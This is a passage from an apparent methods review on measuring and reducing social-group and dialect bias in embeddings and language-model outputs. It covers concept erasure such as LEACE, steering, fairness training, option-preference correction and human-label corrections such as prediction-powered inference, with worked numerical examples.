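r(x) = x − k(x) δ, where k(x) = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The number k(x) is a linear estimate of which group the text comes from, scaled so that its average is exactly one higher in one group than in the other. Subtracting k(x) δ from every embedding therefore removes the difference in means. After fitting the formula, the researcher can apply it to new texts without group labels.

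Iterative nullspace projection, an earlier method than LEACE, repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction the probe used. When used to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, it deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of that information behind. LEACE removed all the part-of-speech information that a linear probe could use by deleting only 17 dimensions.

The guarantee covers any linear use of the embeddings, including a dot product with a fixed reference vector and the predictions of a linear regression. It covers cosine similarity only approximately, because the cosine also depends on each vector's length. It does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose half of one group's texts have +1 on some dimension and half have −1, while all of the other group's texts have 0. Both groups have a mean of zero, so logistic regression gives that dimension no weight, but a classifier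 that squares the value identifies the group every time.

Even a linear classifier can stay biased after gender is erased from the embeddings it uses. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT embeddings of online biographies and measured the gap between how often a classifier correctly identified women's and men's occupations. The typical gap across occupations fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement. Researchers who fit their own regression or classifier after erasure are in this second, less favourable situation.

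Nonlinear methods can erase more, but their results are harder to verify. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, removed gender from BERT representations while harming the prediction of professions less than competing nonlinear methods did. They also point out that with existing nonlinear methods, it is unclear whether the attribute is gone or just harder to find. *MUtE* (2026) still describes general nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

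### Removing a document's source or language

Removal has worked most clearly for attributes that have little to do with a text's meaning. A political scientist who clusters senators' tweets and bill summaries to find topics such as immigration or health may instead get separate clusters of tweets and bills. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove information about source or language from ten models' document embeddings.

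In one test, they clustered newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that human coders had sorted into 21 policy topics. Erasing information about the source from the embeddings made the clusters match the topics better in all ten models and for every combination of sources. For bills and newspapers, cluster purity, which measures how close each cluster comes to containing a single topic, rose from 0.38 to 0.55 in one of the better models.

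In another test, they used the German summary of a Swiss court ruling to search for the French one, and vice versa. With the mid-sized version of E5, a multilingual model, the right summary was the closest match 18% of the time before erasure and 75% afterwards. With MiniLM, the rate rose only from 0.8% to 3%. Erasure can remove the gap between two languages, but presumably it cannot compensate when a model represents one of them poorly.

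The gains were largest where a single axis accounted for much of the variation in the embeddings (a correlation of 0.79), since that axis was often the source or language. Fan and colleagues also applied erasers fitted on one collection to unrelated search and similarity tasks, and found no loss of quality. However, erasing the source did not help with news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which supplied only a handful of texts. Their algebra also assumes that source and content are uncorrelated. If bills are mostly about taxes and tweets mostly about elections, erasing the source also removes some information about the topic.

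### Erasing without labels

Old collections often lack reliable records of where each text came from. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to remove this information from embeddings without such records. The simplest deletes the axis along which the embeddings vary most. The second sorts the embeddings into clusters and gives LEACE the cluster numbers in place of real labels. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each embedding into a few active features, to find directions for LEACE to remove.

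The table shows results for the small version of E5 on Swiss rulings in three languages and on US Supreme Court summaries from three sources. The AUC measures how well a linear probe still recovers the language or source from held-out texts, where 0.5 is chance. "Found" is the share of searches in which the matching document was among the ten closest.

| Method | Swiss: AUC | Swiss: found | US: AUC | US: found |
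|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.999 | 49% | 0.999 | 63% |
| Main axis deleted | 0.906 | 90% | 0.882 | 72% |
| LEACE with clusters | 0.577 | 97% | 0.699 | 79% |
| LEACE with sparse autoencoder | 0.615 | 92% | 0.727 | 77% |
| LEACE with true labels | 0.577 | 97% | 0.615 | 80% |

On the Swiss rulings, clustering worked as well as the true labels because the clusters matched the three languages. It failed with MiniLM embeddings of the Supreme Court summaries, where the clusters were almost unrelated to the source and the AUC stayed at 0.950. Without labels, a researcher cannot easily tell whether the clusters match the groups.

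Label-free erasure is a doubtful choice for removing information about social groups. Kiepura and colleagues tested it only on language and source, which often dominate an embedding. Gender or dialect usually has a much weaker effect, so the main axis or the largest clusters in a set of interviews are more likely to reflect topic, and deleting them would delete content.

The study also shows that an attribute can remain in the embeddings without doing much harm. After LEACE was applied with the true labels, a small neural network could still recover the language of the Swiss rulings with an AUC of 0.923. But the search found nearly twice as many matches as before LEACE, because it relies on cosine similarity, which does not capture complicated patterns.

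### When the attribute is part of the meaning

Removing a document's source from its embedding is easy to justify, because few researchers want the similarity between two rulings to depend on who summarised them. Removing gender is harder to justify when the texts are about gendered experience. Women write about pregnancy more often than men do, and more of them have been sexually harassed at work. LEACE treats any resulting difference between men's and women's average embeddings as gender information and removes it.

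Suppose one dimension of an embedding is 1 for interviews that describe childbirth and 0 for all others. It averages 0.30 for women and 0.02 for men, so LEACE has to remove a difference of 0.28. If the groups are equally large and the embeddings identify gender perfectly, LEACE lowers every woman's value by 0.14 and raises every man's by 0.14. A woman who describes childbirth then scores 0.86, a man who doesn't scores 0.14, and a woman who doesn't scores −0.14, which has no sensible interpretation.

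Erasure also rules out comparing the groups themselves, because after LEACE every linear score has the same average for women and men, whether the original difference was real or an artefact. Erasure therefore suits studies in which the erased attribute is a nuisance variable, such as a comparison of patients with controls or a search for interviews about the same event.

The damage that debiasing does to other meanings is harder to measure than it looks. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) examined three sets of static vectors after debiasing based on the Stereotype Content Model, a model from social psychology that describes stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth and competence. The debiasing weakens the directions for both dimensions in the vectors for social groups. The study compared three ways of weakening them, using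 more than 1,600 vectors that each combined a gender term and a race term.

Kocadag and colleagues ranked these combined vectors by their similarity to words for warmth and competence, before and after debiasing. The two rankings correlated at 0.997 or higher in every setting, which they interpret as a sign that the embeddings kept their meaning. It could equally mean that debiasing changed little, because a group's similarity to words for warmth and competence is the association the method was supposed to weaken. They did not separately measure how much bias remained.

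A second test measured the share of analogies that the debiased vectors completed acceptably. For the combined vectors, it was about 2–3% in word2vec, 8–13% in GloVe and 11–14% in Numberbatch, a set of vectors that also draws on a knowledge graph. The results tables give no scores for the same vectors before debiasing, so the loss is unknown. Kocadag and colleagues did not test the vectors in an application, and they acknowledge that bias may persist in other directions. Comparing the embeddings with human judgements before and after erasure, on the study's own texts, would be more informative.

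### Why equal averages create gaps within occupations

Overall erasure has a further limit that no better algorithm can remove. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that it conflicts with fair treatment inside categories whenever the category and the group are associated. The algebra is short. Let W be 1 for people in some occupation and 0 for everyone else, let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose that the average of a linear score is

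average score = tW + cZ

Here t is how much the occupation raises the score, and c is the gap between women and men in the same occupation. If 70% of women and 30% of men are in the occupation, women average 0.7t + c overall and men average 0.3t. LEACE makes these two averages equal:

0.7t + c = 0.3t, so c = −0.4t

Women now score lower than men both among people in the occupation and among people outside it. With t = 1, the averages are:

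| | In the occupation | Not in the occupation | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Men | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The gap c is −t times the difference between the shares of women and men who are in the occupation. It is zero only if the shares are equal or if t is zero, in which case the score contains no information about the occupation. The proof by He, Li and colleagues also allows the occupation to raise women's and men's scores by different amounts. The conflict then shows up partly as the difference between these amounts, but it doesn't go away.

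Nonlinear erasure has the same problem. If the embeddings were independent of gender but still informative about occupation, they would have to contain some information about gender among people in the same occupation. This may partly explain why the refitted biography classifier stayed biased, since its gap is measured between women and men within each occupation.

### Erasing within categories

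The alternative is to set c to zero and let the overall averages differ. In the example, women would average 0.7t and men 0.3t, and the whole difference would come from their occupations. He, Li and colleagues call their version task-conditional LEACE. It computes the difference between the group means separately inside and outside the occupation, then removes both differences with one transformation. Fitting the transformation requires group and occupation labels, but applying it to new texts doesn't.

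The experiments used images, not text. In the more realistic one, the embeddings came from 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung played the part of the occupation, and a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it, played the part of gender. The two were strongly associated, with a collapsed lung in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUCs for embeddings from a model trained on radiographs:

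| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among people with the same diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among people with the same diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE made the linear classifier much worse, in the way the algebra predicts. Collapsed lungs with a tube had been easier to recognise than those without, but after LEACE they were harder. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three-quarters of this loss, and among people with the same diagnosis it removed information about the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE did. Some information about the tube remained with both methods.

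A simpler method predicts each embedding from the group label and subtracts the prediction, which for two groups amounts to centring each group on the same mean. Among people with the same diagnosis, this made the tube easier for a neural network to detect than with no erasure, raising AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 depending on the model. Researchers who centre embeddings by group should expect the same result when group and category are strongly associated.

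The other experiment used celebrity photographs, embeddings from four models, and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Task-conditional LEACE helped mainly in the one-third of pairs whose attributes were most strongly associated, where it avoided about two-thirds of the loss that came from comparing people in different groups. In the one-third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than ordinary LEACE. Averaged over all pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

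Nobody seems to have tested the method on a social group in text. The algebra still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the embeddings represent, but the size of the benefit may differ. Small groups are a particular concern. Only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung were available for fitting each eraser, which is too few to estimate a difference in 768 dimensions well. Interview studies often have fewer people than that in total.

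### Choosing between overall and conditional erasure

The choice between overall and conditional erasure depends on which group differences the researcher regards as legitimate. Overall erasure suits a nuisance variable, such as the website a text came from, when average scores should not differ by that variable at all. Conditional erasure suits cases where groups may legitimately differ because of another known variable, such as diagnosis or occupation. If that other variable has the same distribution in every group, the two goals don't conflict, and ordinary LEACE is simpler and needs fewer labels.

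In the psychiatric example from the previous section, AAE speakers made up 60% of the patients and 30% of the controls, and an artefact of −0.05 in their scores turned a true difference of −0.030 between patients and controls into −0.045. If half the participants are patients, about 67% of AAE speakers and 36% of SAE speakers are patients. Overall erasure of dialect would therefore also remove the part of the illness effect that coincides with dialect, leaving a difference of about −0.027. Conditional erasure would give the true difference of −0.030. Both estimates assume that the score is linear and that erasure does no other damage.

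Overall erasure is slightly inaccurate here but far better than doing nothing, and its error grows with the association. For a single score, though, estimating the difference within each dialect gives the same −0.030 without changing the embeddings. Erasure is more useful when a search, clustering or large regression uses whole vectors.

Whichever method researchers choose, they should fit it on one part of the data and check it on another. On the data used for fitting, a linear probe performs at chance after LEACE by construction, so that result proves nothing. Several checks on the held-out part are worth the effort:

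- Train a linear and a nonlinear probe to predict the group, both overall and within each diagnosis or occupation. The radiograph embeddings looked safe in overall checks, although the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis.
- Repeat the swap test and the comparison with human labels from the earlier sections.
- Measure how well the score agrees with human judgements before and after erasure, separately for each group, since erasure may cost one group more accuracy than another.
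- Erase a random direction as well, or several if the real eraser removes several, and see how far the study's main estimate moves. Belrose and colleagues used this kind of control to separate the effect of removing a concept from the effect of disturbing the vectors.
- Refit any regression or classifier on the erased embeddings before measuring its bias, because refitting undid most of the improvement in the biography experiment.

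## Changing the model, the prompt or the scoring

Concept erasure changes only embeddings, so it cannot help a study that uses token probabilities or written labels. Researchers can also change the text, the model, or the scores behind an answer. Their options depend on how much of the model they can reach:

| Remedy | What changes | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymising or rewriting texts | Input text | Any access, including a commercial service |
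| Debiasing instructions | Prompt | Any access to a model that follows instructions |
| Correcting for option preferences | Scores of the answer options | Log-probabilities and about 100 labelled examples |
| Activation steering | Hidden states while the model runs | Hidden states and paired texts |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | Weights | Weights and text to train on |
| Training with a fairness objective | Weights | Weights, and group labels, word lists or paired texts |

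Debiasing instructions are the easiest to try, but Sivakumar and colleagues found their effects uneven.

Anonymising the text is almost as easy. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that most of the embedding models it examined placed a story closer to one with the opposite meaning but the same main character's name than to the same story with different names. Replacing every name with a neutral placeholder removes this effect, but leaves other clues to a person's group. The equivalent for dialect is to translate African American English into Standard American English before extraction, but any translation errors would then affect only speakers of African American English, creating a new source of differential error.

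### Counterfactual data augmentation

In counterfactual data augmentation, the researcher copies each training sentence that mentions a group, swaps the group words in the copy, and trains the model further on the originals and copies together. If "nurse" appears with "she" in 80 sentences and with "he" in 20, the enlarged text has 100 of each. But the model has already learned from far more text, so further training may weaken the association without removing it.

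*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) applies the method to BERT and three related models. The method suits groups whose words come in pairs, such as "businessman" and "businesswoman", but no simple list of word swaps turns Standard American English into African American English.

Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, tested whether debiasing in English helps in languages with less text online, such as Thai and Indonesian. They compared three methods on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, using only English Wikipedia:

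- counterfactual data augmentation;
- further training with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training;
- SentenceDebias, which finds a bias direction from swapped sentences and projects it out of the final hidden states.

They measured bias with 1,042 pairs from CrowS-Pairs, machine-translated into four languages. Their score is the average gap between the model's scores for the two sentences in a pair, ignoring its direction, divided by the typical size of those scores. The table shows how much each method lowered it:

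| Language | Score before | Data augmentation | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.1 | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Russian | 38.3 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Indonesian | 50.4 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 50.8 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Thai | 63.4 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |

All three methods carried over to the other languages to some extent. In Thai and Indonesian, however, data augmentation did no better than dropout, which uses no information about social groups. Much of the effect of data augmentation in those two languages may therefore come from the extra training.

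SentenceDebias did best, which Zhou and Lu attribute to a bias direction that the languages share. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the score also falls when a model understands less. Zhou and Lu make this point about Qwen 2.5, which scored low in Thai, a language it does not properly support. Deleting a direction from the final layer could lower the score in the same way, so the reductions need checking against the model's accuracy in each language. Even after SentenceDebias, the Thai score would be about 42, higher than the English score before any debiasing.

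### Training with a fairness objective

A fairness objective adds a penalty for biased behaviour to the loss that training minimises. One version penalises reliance on particular words:

loss = task loss + α Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is how much the model's prediction changes when word w is removed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a hate speech classifier, the words might be group names such as "Muslim". A second version, adversarial training, uses a probe:

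loss = task loss − λ × probe's loss

A probe learns to predict the group from the hidden states, while the model learns to do its task and make the probe fail. A penalty can also act on the embeddings directly. *LightFair* (2025) tunes the text encoder of an image generator in which "CEO" lay closer to images of men and "nurse" closer to images of women, and constrains the distances between embeddings during tuning.

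Few researchers want to repeat such training for every study, so it matters whether the benefit lasts. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* tested this in 2020 with RoBERTa. The researchers fine-tuned the model on one task with a fairness objective, discarded the classifier on top, and fine-tuned the rest on a second task without further bias mitigation.

For dialect, both tasks were to detect toxic tweets. The researchers tested on a large set of tweets in African American English and assumed they were all harmless, so every flagged tweet counted as a false alarm. The false alarm rate was 21.2% with no first task, 21.0% after a first task without mitigation, and 18.8% after adversarial training. Applying either fairness objective directly to the second task raised the rate slightly.

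The results for hate speech were harder to credit to the fairness objective. The gaps in false alarms between group names shrank, but mostly they also shrank after a first task without mitigation. For gender, the first task was predicting occupations and the second was resolving pronouns. The gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences was smallest with no first task, at 8.0 points, compared with 10.5 after an ordinary first task and 9.3 after a debiased one. Overall, these effects are small but more encouraging than Steed and colleagues' finding that debiasing embeddings before fine-tuning made little difference.

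The most relevant test for researchers who extract embeddings kept the debiased encoder frozen and trained only a new classifier on the second task. In the dialect experiment, the false alarm rate rose to 35.2%, and task accuracy fell from 91.2% to 83.3%. Freezing reduced bias in one of the two hate speech experiments and mostly increased it in the other. The paper suggests that a frozen encoder leaves the classifier with only simple and misleading patterns to use. Debiasing an encoder therefore does not guarantee less biased embeddings, even if its weights stay frozen afterwards.

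### Tuning on matched dialects

Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give equal trait ratings to the AAE and SAE versions of the same tweet. The target for both was the model's original rating of the SAE version. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between dialects shrank for only half of the 12 traits. The paper gives conflicting lists of which traits improved, so the results for individual traits are unreliable. When the model rated both versions side by side, the gap grew for most traits. Telling the model to ignore dialect sometimes worked better than tuning it, but the effect varied more between runs.

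Two features of the test make even the average effect uncertain. With 173 test pairs, the margin of error for each gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, and many of the original gaps were not much larger. Refusals to rate tweets also fell after tuning, from 42% to about 5% for AAE tweets and from 39% to about 3% for SAE tweets. Kondapally and colleagues left refusals out of the analysis, so the figures before and after tuning partly describe different tweets.

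They also warn that equal ratings may be superficial. Training on the final ratings does not require the hidden states for the two dialects to become more alike, so it is a poor choice for a study that uses embeddings.

### Separating dialect from translation

When researchers translate text to compare two dialects, a change in meaning can look like bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses back-translation to address this. A language model translated 17,479 tweets from African American English (AAE) into Standard American English and back into AAE. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled the sentiment of all three versions as positive, negative or neutral.

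If a model gives the original tweet and its back-translation different labels, the translation may have changed the meaning, so the main measure ignores that tweet. It also uses only tweets whose back-translations sounded natural to native speakers. Among the rest, it counts how often the AAE and SAE labels match:

cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translated AAE label)

Conditional Dialect Group Invariance considers only translation-stable posts. Labels differed by dialect for 13% to 48% of these posts, depending on the model. Without this condition, the range was 15% to 53%, so the paper concludes that translation explains little of the disagreement.

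Requiring the two AAE labels to match does not remove random error. A model that picked among three labels at random would give both AAE versions the same label a third of the time, and the SAE label would differ in two-thirds of those cases even though dialect had no effect. It is therefore worth checking how often each model gave the two AAE versions the same label, which can be calculated from other figures in the paper. Llama gave all three versions the same label for 27.8% of tweets. When its two AAE labels matched, the SAE label matched them 56.1% of the time. The two AAE labels therefore matched for about 50% of tweets (0.278 / 0.561).

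| Model | Same label for both AAE versions | Same label for AAE and SAE | Different label in SAE, stable posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 85% | 13% |
| Phi-4 14B | 94% | 81% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 91% | 80% | 19% |
| Phi-3 14B | 97% | 78% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 46% | 49% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 47% | 48% |

In the first four models, changing the dialect clearly changed the labels more often than translating back and forth within AAE. The last two models changed their labels about as often between two AAE versions as between AAE and SAE. Their high figures mostly reflect unreliable labels, so 13% to 21% is a better estimate of the effect of dialect.

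For a study, the direction of the changes matters as much as their number. A smaller sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, also used in the paper, labelled 19% of the AAE tweets and 25% of their SAE translations as positive. Some of this difference may come from the translations. If it comes from dialect, a study comparing the mood of AAE and SAE speakers could find a gap of six percentage points where none exists.

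The paper then split each tweet in two and compared the probabilities of AAE and SAE endings. All six models gave SAE endings a higher probability, even after an AAE beginning. The difference was largest in texts with constructions such as "ain't nobody". Part of the difference may be harmless, because AAE has many informal spellings and even a model that predicted the dialect perfectly would have to divide its probability among them.

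### Activation steering

To reduce the bias, the same paper adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it runs. It computes the average difference between the hidden states of 7,000 paired AAE and SAE texts at each layer and scales it to length 1. The result is a dialect direction v. At each of four chosen layers, every token's hidden state h becomes

h′ = h + βwv

where β is the overall strength and w is the layer's share of it. To choose the layers, the researchers added noise to the AAE words in a text, restored the clean hidden state at one layer at a time, and kept the layers where this did most to raise the probability of an AAE ending.

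The table shows the effect of increasing the strength in Phi-4. Perplexity is usually the exponential of average surprisal, and here it is calculated for endings in the same dialect as the beginning.

| Strength β | AAE perplexity | SAE perplexity | Same sentiment label in both dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121.9 | 26.5 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 110.2 | 29.0 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 111.4 | 28.7 | 85% |
| 1.0 | 140.3 | 45.2 | 87% |

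Steering at full strength made Phi-4 worse at predicting both dialects, so the researchers chose a strength of 0.6. Across the six models, steering raised agreement between AAE and SAE sentiment labels by 4 to 14 percentage points on new tweets, while LoRA tuning raised it by at most 5 points. When the models had to choose an ending for an AAE text, they picked the AAE one 18 to 24 points more often. SAE perplexity rose by less than 5% in five models and by 19% in Phi-3. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points.

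Steering is less useful for a reading study. In Phi-4, AAE endings had about 2.2 bits more surprisal per token than SAE endings before steering and about 1.9 bits more afterwards. Across the models, steering closed only about 5% to 15% of this gap. The gap shrank most in Phi-3, mainly because the model became worse at predicting SAE.

It may not help embeddings at all. Steering adds the same vector to every text, so if a researcher takes the hidden states right after the first steered layer, any linear score a · h keeps its gap between texts:

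a · (h₁ + βwv) − a · (h₂ + βwv) = a · (h₁ − h₂)

LEACE can close such a gap because it subtracts a different amount from each text's embedding. Steering can change the gap only in later layers, whose calculations are not linear. The paper tests labels and probabilities but not embeddings, so anyone who wants to steer a model before taking embeddings from it would need to measure the effect first.

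### Correcting for option preferences

When a model chooses among answer options, researchers can correct the scores without touching the model. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, estimate how strongly a model favours each option and subtract that preference. They take about 100 questions with known answers, with each option correct equally often, and average each option's log-probability over these calibration questions. For every other question,

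corrected score of option k = log p(k) − average log p(k) on the calibration questions

and the option with the highest corrected score becomes the answer.

The method helps most when the preference is strong. On one set of yes–no reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer about 91% of the time. Correction split its answers almost evenly between yes and no and raised its accuracy from 59% to 88%. On four-option exam questions, its answers were already much more balanced, and correction changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

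The correction has to be specific to the study. Bhatt and Ivanova tried reusing corrections with a different dataset, model or prompt, and counted a reuse as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. This happened in 22% of cases for a new dataset and in 10% for a new model or a new prompt.

The calibration questions also need a balanced mix of correct answers. If the answer to 80% of them were "supportive", the average would partly reflect that real majority, and subtracting the average would remove part of the majority from the results. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a researcher cannot build a balanced set for them. The method therefore suits coding texts better than simulating surveys.

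Nor does it remove stereotypes. Suppose a model codes whether a speaker sounds capable, with A for "capable" and B for "not capable". The log-odds of A are the sum of three parts:

- 0.5 if the speaker is capable by human judgement, and −0.5 if not;
- 1.5 for a general preference for A;
- −1.2 if the text is in AAE.

With equal numbers of all four kinds of text in the calibration set, the average is 0.9. Subtracting it gives:

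| Text | Log-odds before | Code before | Log-odds after | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, capable | 2.0 | A | 1.1 | A |
| SAE, not capable | 1.0 | A | 0.1 | A |
| AAE, capable | 0.8 | A | −0.1 | B |
| AAE, not capable | −0.2 | B | −1.1 | B |

After the correction, the model picks A and B equally often. But the gap between SAE and AAE texts with the same content is still 1.2, because the correction subtracts the same number from every text. The results even look worse, because the model still codes all SAE speakers as capable but now codes no AAE speakers that way, down from half.

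Using a separate balanced calibration set for each dialect would fix this example, because the averages would then be 1.5 for SAE and 0.3 for AAE. This requires human labels for both groups and works only if the stereotype shifts every AAE text by about the same amount.

### Comparability with earlier studies

All of these remedies make new results harder to compare with old ones. Surprisal from a tuned or steered model is a different measurement from surprisal from the original model, and a clinical cut-off for coherence scores may no longer separate the same patients. Even changing the prompt makes likelihoods incomparable, which is why *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports no perplexities for its prompt-based methods.

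Researchers who change the model, prompt or scoring to reduce bias should run their texts through both the original and the changed version and report the main estimate from each. For example, if the difference between patients and controls is 0.045 with the original model and 0.031 with the changed one, readers can see how much the change affects the estimate. If the paper gives only the second figure, they cannot tell whether a disagreement with an earlier study comes from the patients or from the model. Depending on the change, other researchers will also need the tuned weights, the steering vector and its strength, the exact prompt, or the averages that the correction subtracted.

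## Correcting the study's estimates with human labels

A researcher can also label a sample of texts by hand and use those labels to correct the final statistic, without changing the embeddings, the text, the model or its scores as the earlier remedies do. This needs no access to the model's weights, so it works with commercial services. It also corrects errors that nobody thought to test for, as long as the human labels are right.

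### A false gap between two groups

Suppose a study uses a classifier built on embeddings to find social media posts that express loneliness. It has 100,000 posts from each of two groups, A and B, and in both groups 30% of the posts are lonely. The classifier detects 90% of lonely posts in either group (its sensitivity). It correctly passes over 95% of the other posts in group A but only 85% in group B (its specificity). The study would then report these rates:

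group A: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%

group B: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 37.5%

The classifier labels 90% of all posts correctly, yet it produces a 7-point gap between groups A and B where none exists. In group A, false alarms on 3.5% of posts nearly cancel out misses on 3%, so the estimated rate is only 0.5 points too high. In group B, misses stay at 3% but false alarms rise to 10.5%, so the estimated rate is 7.5 points too high.

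More posts would make the study's wrong estimate more misleading, because the confidence interval would narrow around it. With 1,000 posts per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 7 points plus or minus 4.1. With 100,000 per group, it is 7 points plus or minus 0.4.

### The correction step by step

1. Draw a random sample of posts from each group, and record each post's probability of selection. Here the sample is 400 posts per group.
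2. Have people label these posts from a written definition, without seeing the classifier's answers.
3. For each labelled post, subtract the human label (1 for lonely, 0 for not) from the classifier's label, and average these errors within each group.
4. Subtract each group's average error from its rate over all posts.

In a typical sample from group A, the coders would find 14 false alarms and 12 misses, for an average error of 2/400, or 0.5 points. In group B they would find 42 false alarms and 12 misses, for an average error of 30/400, or 7.5 points. Subtracting these errors gives a corrected rate of 30% for both groups.

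| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 30.5% | 37.5% | 7.0 ± 0.4 |
| Classifier with correction | 30% | 30% | 0 ± 4.3 |
| Human labels alone | 30% | 30% | 0 ± 6.4 |

(A real sample would miss these round numbers by a few points.)

The error has to be measured separately for each group. The average error across both groups is 4 points, and subtracting that from both rates would leave the gap at 7 points.

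The corrected estimate is less precise than the classifier's alone, but its margin of error accounts for the classifier's mistakes. It is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, which would need about 860 labeled posts per group to match it. Narrowing the corrected margin to 2 points would take about 1,900 human labels per group.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this kind of correction in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, adapt it to labels from a language model. For the share of texts that contain some concept, the estimator is

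estimate = average of f over all N texts − average of (f − Y) over the n labelled texts

where f is the model's label and Y the human one. The 95% margin is

1.96 √(σ²(f) / N + σ²(f − Y) / n)

where σ² stands for the variance of the quantity in brackets. The method assumes that the labelled texts are a random sample and that the human labels are correct. It assumes nothing about the model's errors. A more accurate model makes the interval narrower, but the estimate is unbiased even with a poor one.

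Once N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the n labelled texts, so running the model on more texts hardly helps. An estimate from human labels alone has a variance of σ²(Y) / n, so the model helps only if its errors vary less than the true labels do. For a concept found in 5% of texts, the true labels have a variance of 0.048. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time has an error variance of at least 0.09, so using it would widen the interval. One solution is to multiply the model's contribution by a factor estimated from the data, which can shrink to zero if the model doesn't help.

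### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also published in 2023, allows different texts to have different chances of selection. It also trains a new predictor on the human labels, where the basic form of prediction-powered inference uses the model's output directly. Each text gets a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (S / π)(Y − g)

Here g is the prediction, S is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they did not, and π is the probability with which the researcher selected it. Suppose a text's true label is 1, its prediction is 0.8, and it had a 10% chance of selection. If the researcher selects it, its corrected value is 0.8 + 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.8. Otherwise the value stays at 0.8. Over many possible samples the average is

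0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.0

which is the true label. A value of 2.8 says nothing sensible about that single text, but a regression with the corrected values as its outcome gives the right coefficients on average.

The predictor can use the language model's labels, the embeddings and any other variables in the study. Cross-fitting prevents it from memorising the labels it is supposed to predict. The researcher splits the texts into, say, five parts and predicts the labels for each part after training the predictor on the other four.

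The method requires the researcher to know every π, and none may be zero. Labelling only short or easy texts would set π to zero for the rest, and the errors on those texts would stay unknown.

Things are slightly harder when the derived feature is a predictor in the regression and not its outcome. Values like 2.8 would add a lot of artificial spread to the predictor and so flatten its slope. The method instead corrects each text's contribution to the equations that determine the coefficients. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, give the general form:

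contribution = m(X̂) + (S / π)[m(X) − m(X̂)]

X is the human label and X̂ is the prediction. In a linear regression, m is the text's residual multiplied by each of its predictors, and the fitted coefficients make the contributions sum to zero.

### An econometric framework

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, explain why accuracy is such a poor guide to whether a model's labels are safe to use. They treat the model as a black box and ask what happens when a study regresses its labels on some variable W. The result is

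coefficient with model labels = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the model's errors on W

In the loneliness example, W is group membership, but it can also be age, income or several variables at once. The errors average 0.5 points in one group and 7.5 in the other, so the second term is 7 points. If the errors had averaged 7.5 points in both groups, the classifier would have been less accurate, but the estimated gap between the groups would have been right. To correct the coefficient, the researcher estimates the second term on the hand-labelled texts and subtracts it.

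Ludwig and colleagues tested how much the errors matter in practice by having five GPT models label financial news headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral for the company, using nine prompts per model. They then regressed stock returns on the labels. The coefficients varied in size and statistical significance, and sometimes in sign, depending on the model and prompt. A researcher could easily pick whichever of the 45 versions supports a favoured theory. Correcting the estimates with human labels makes this harder, because every version then estimates the same quantity.

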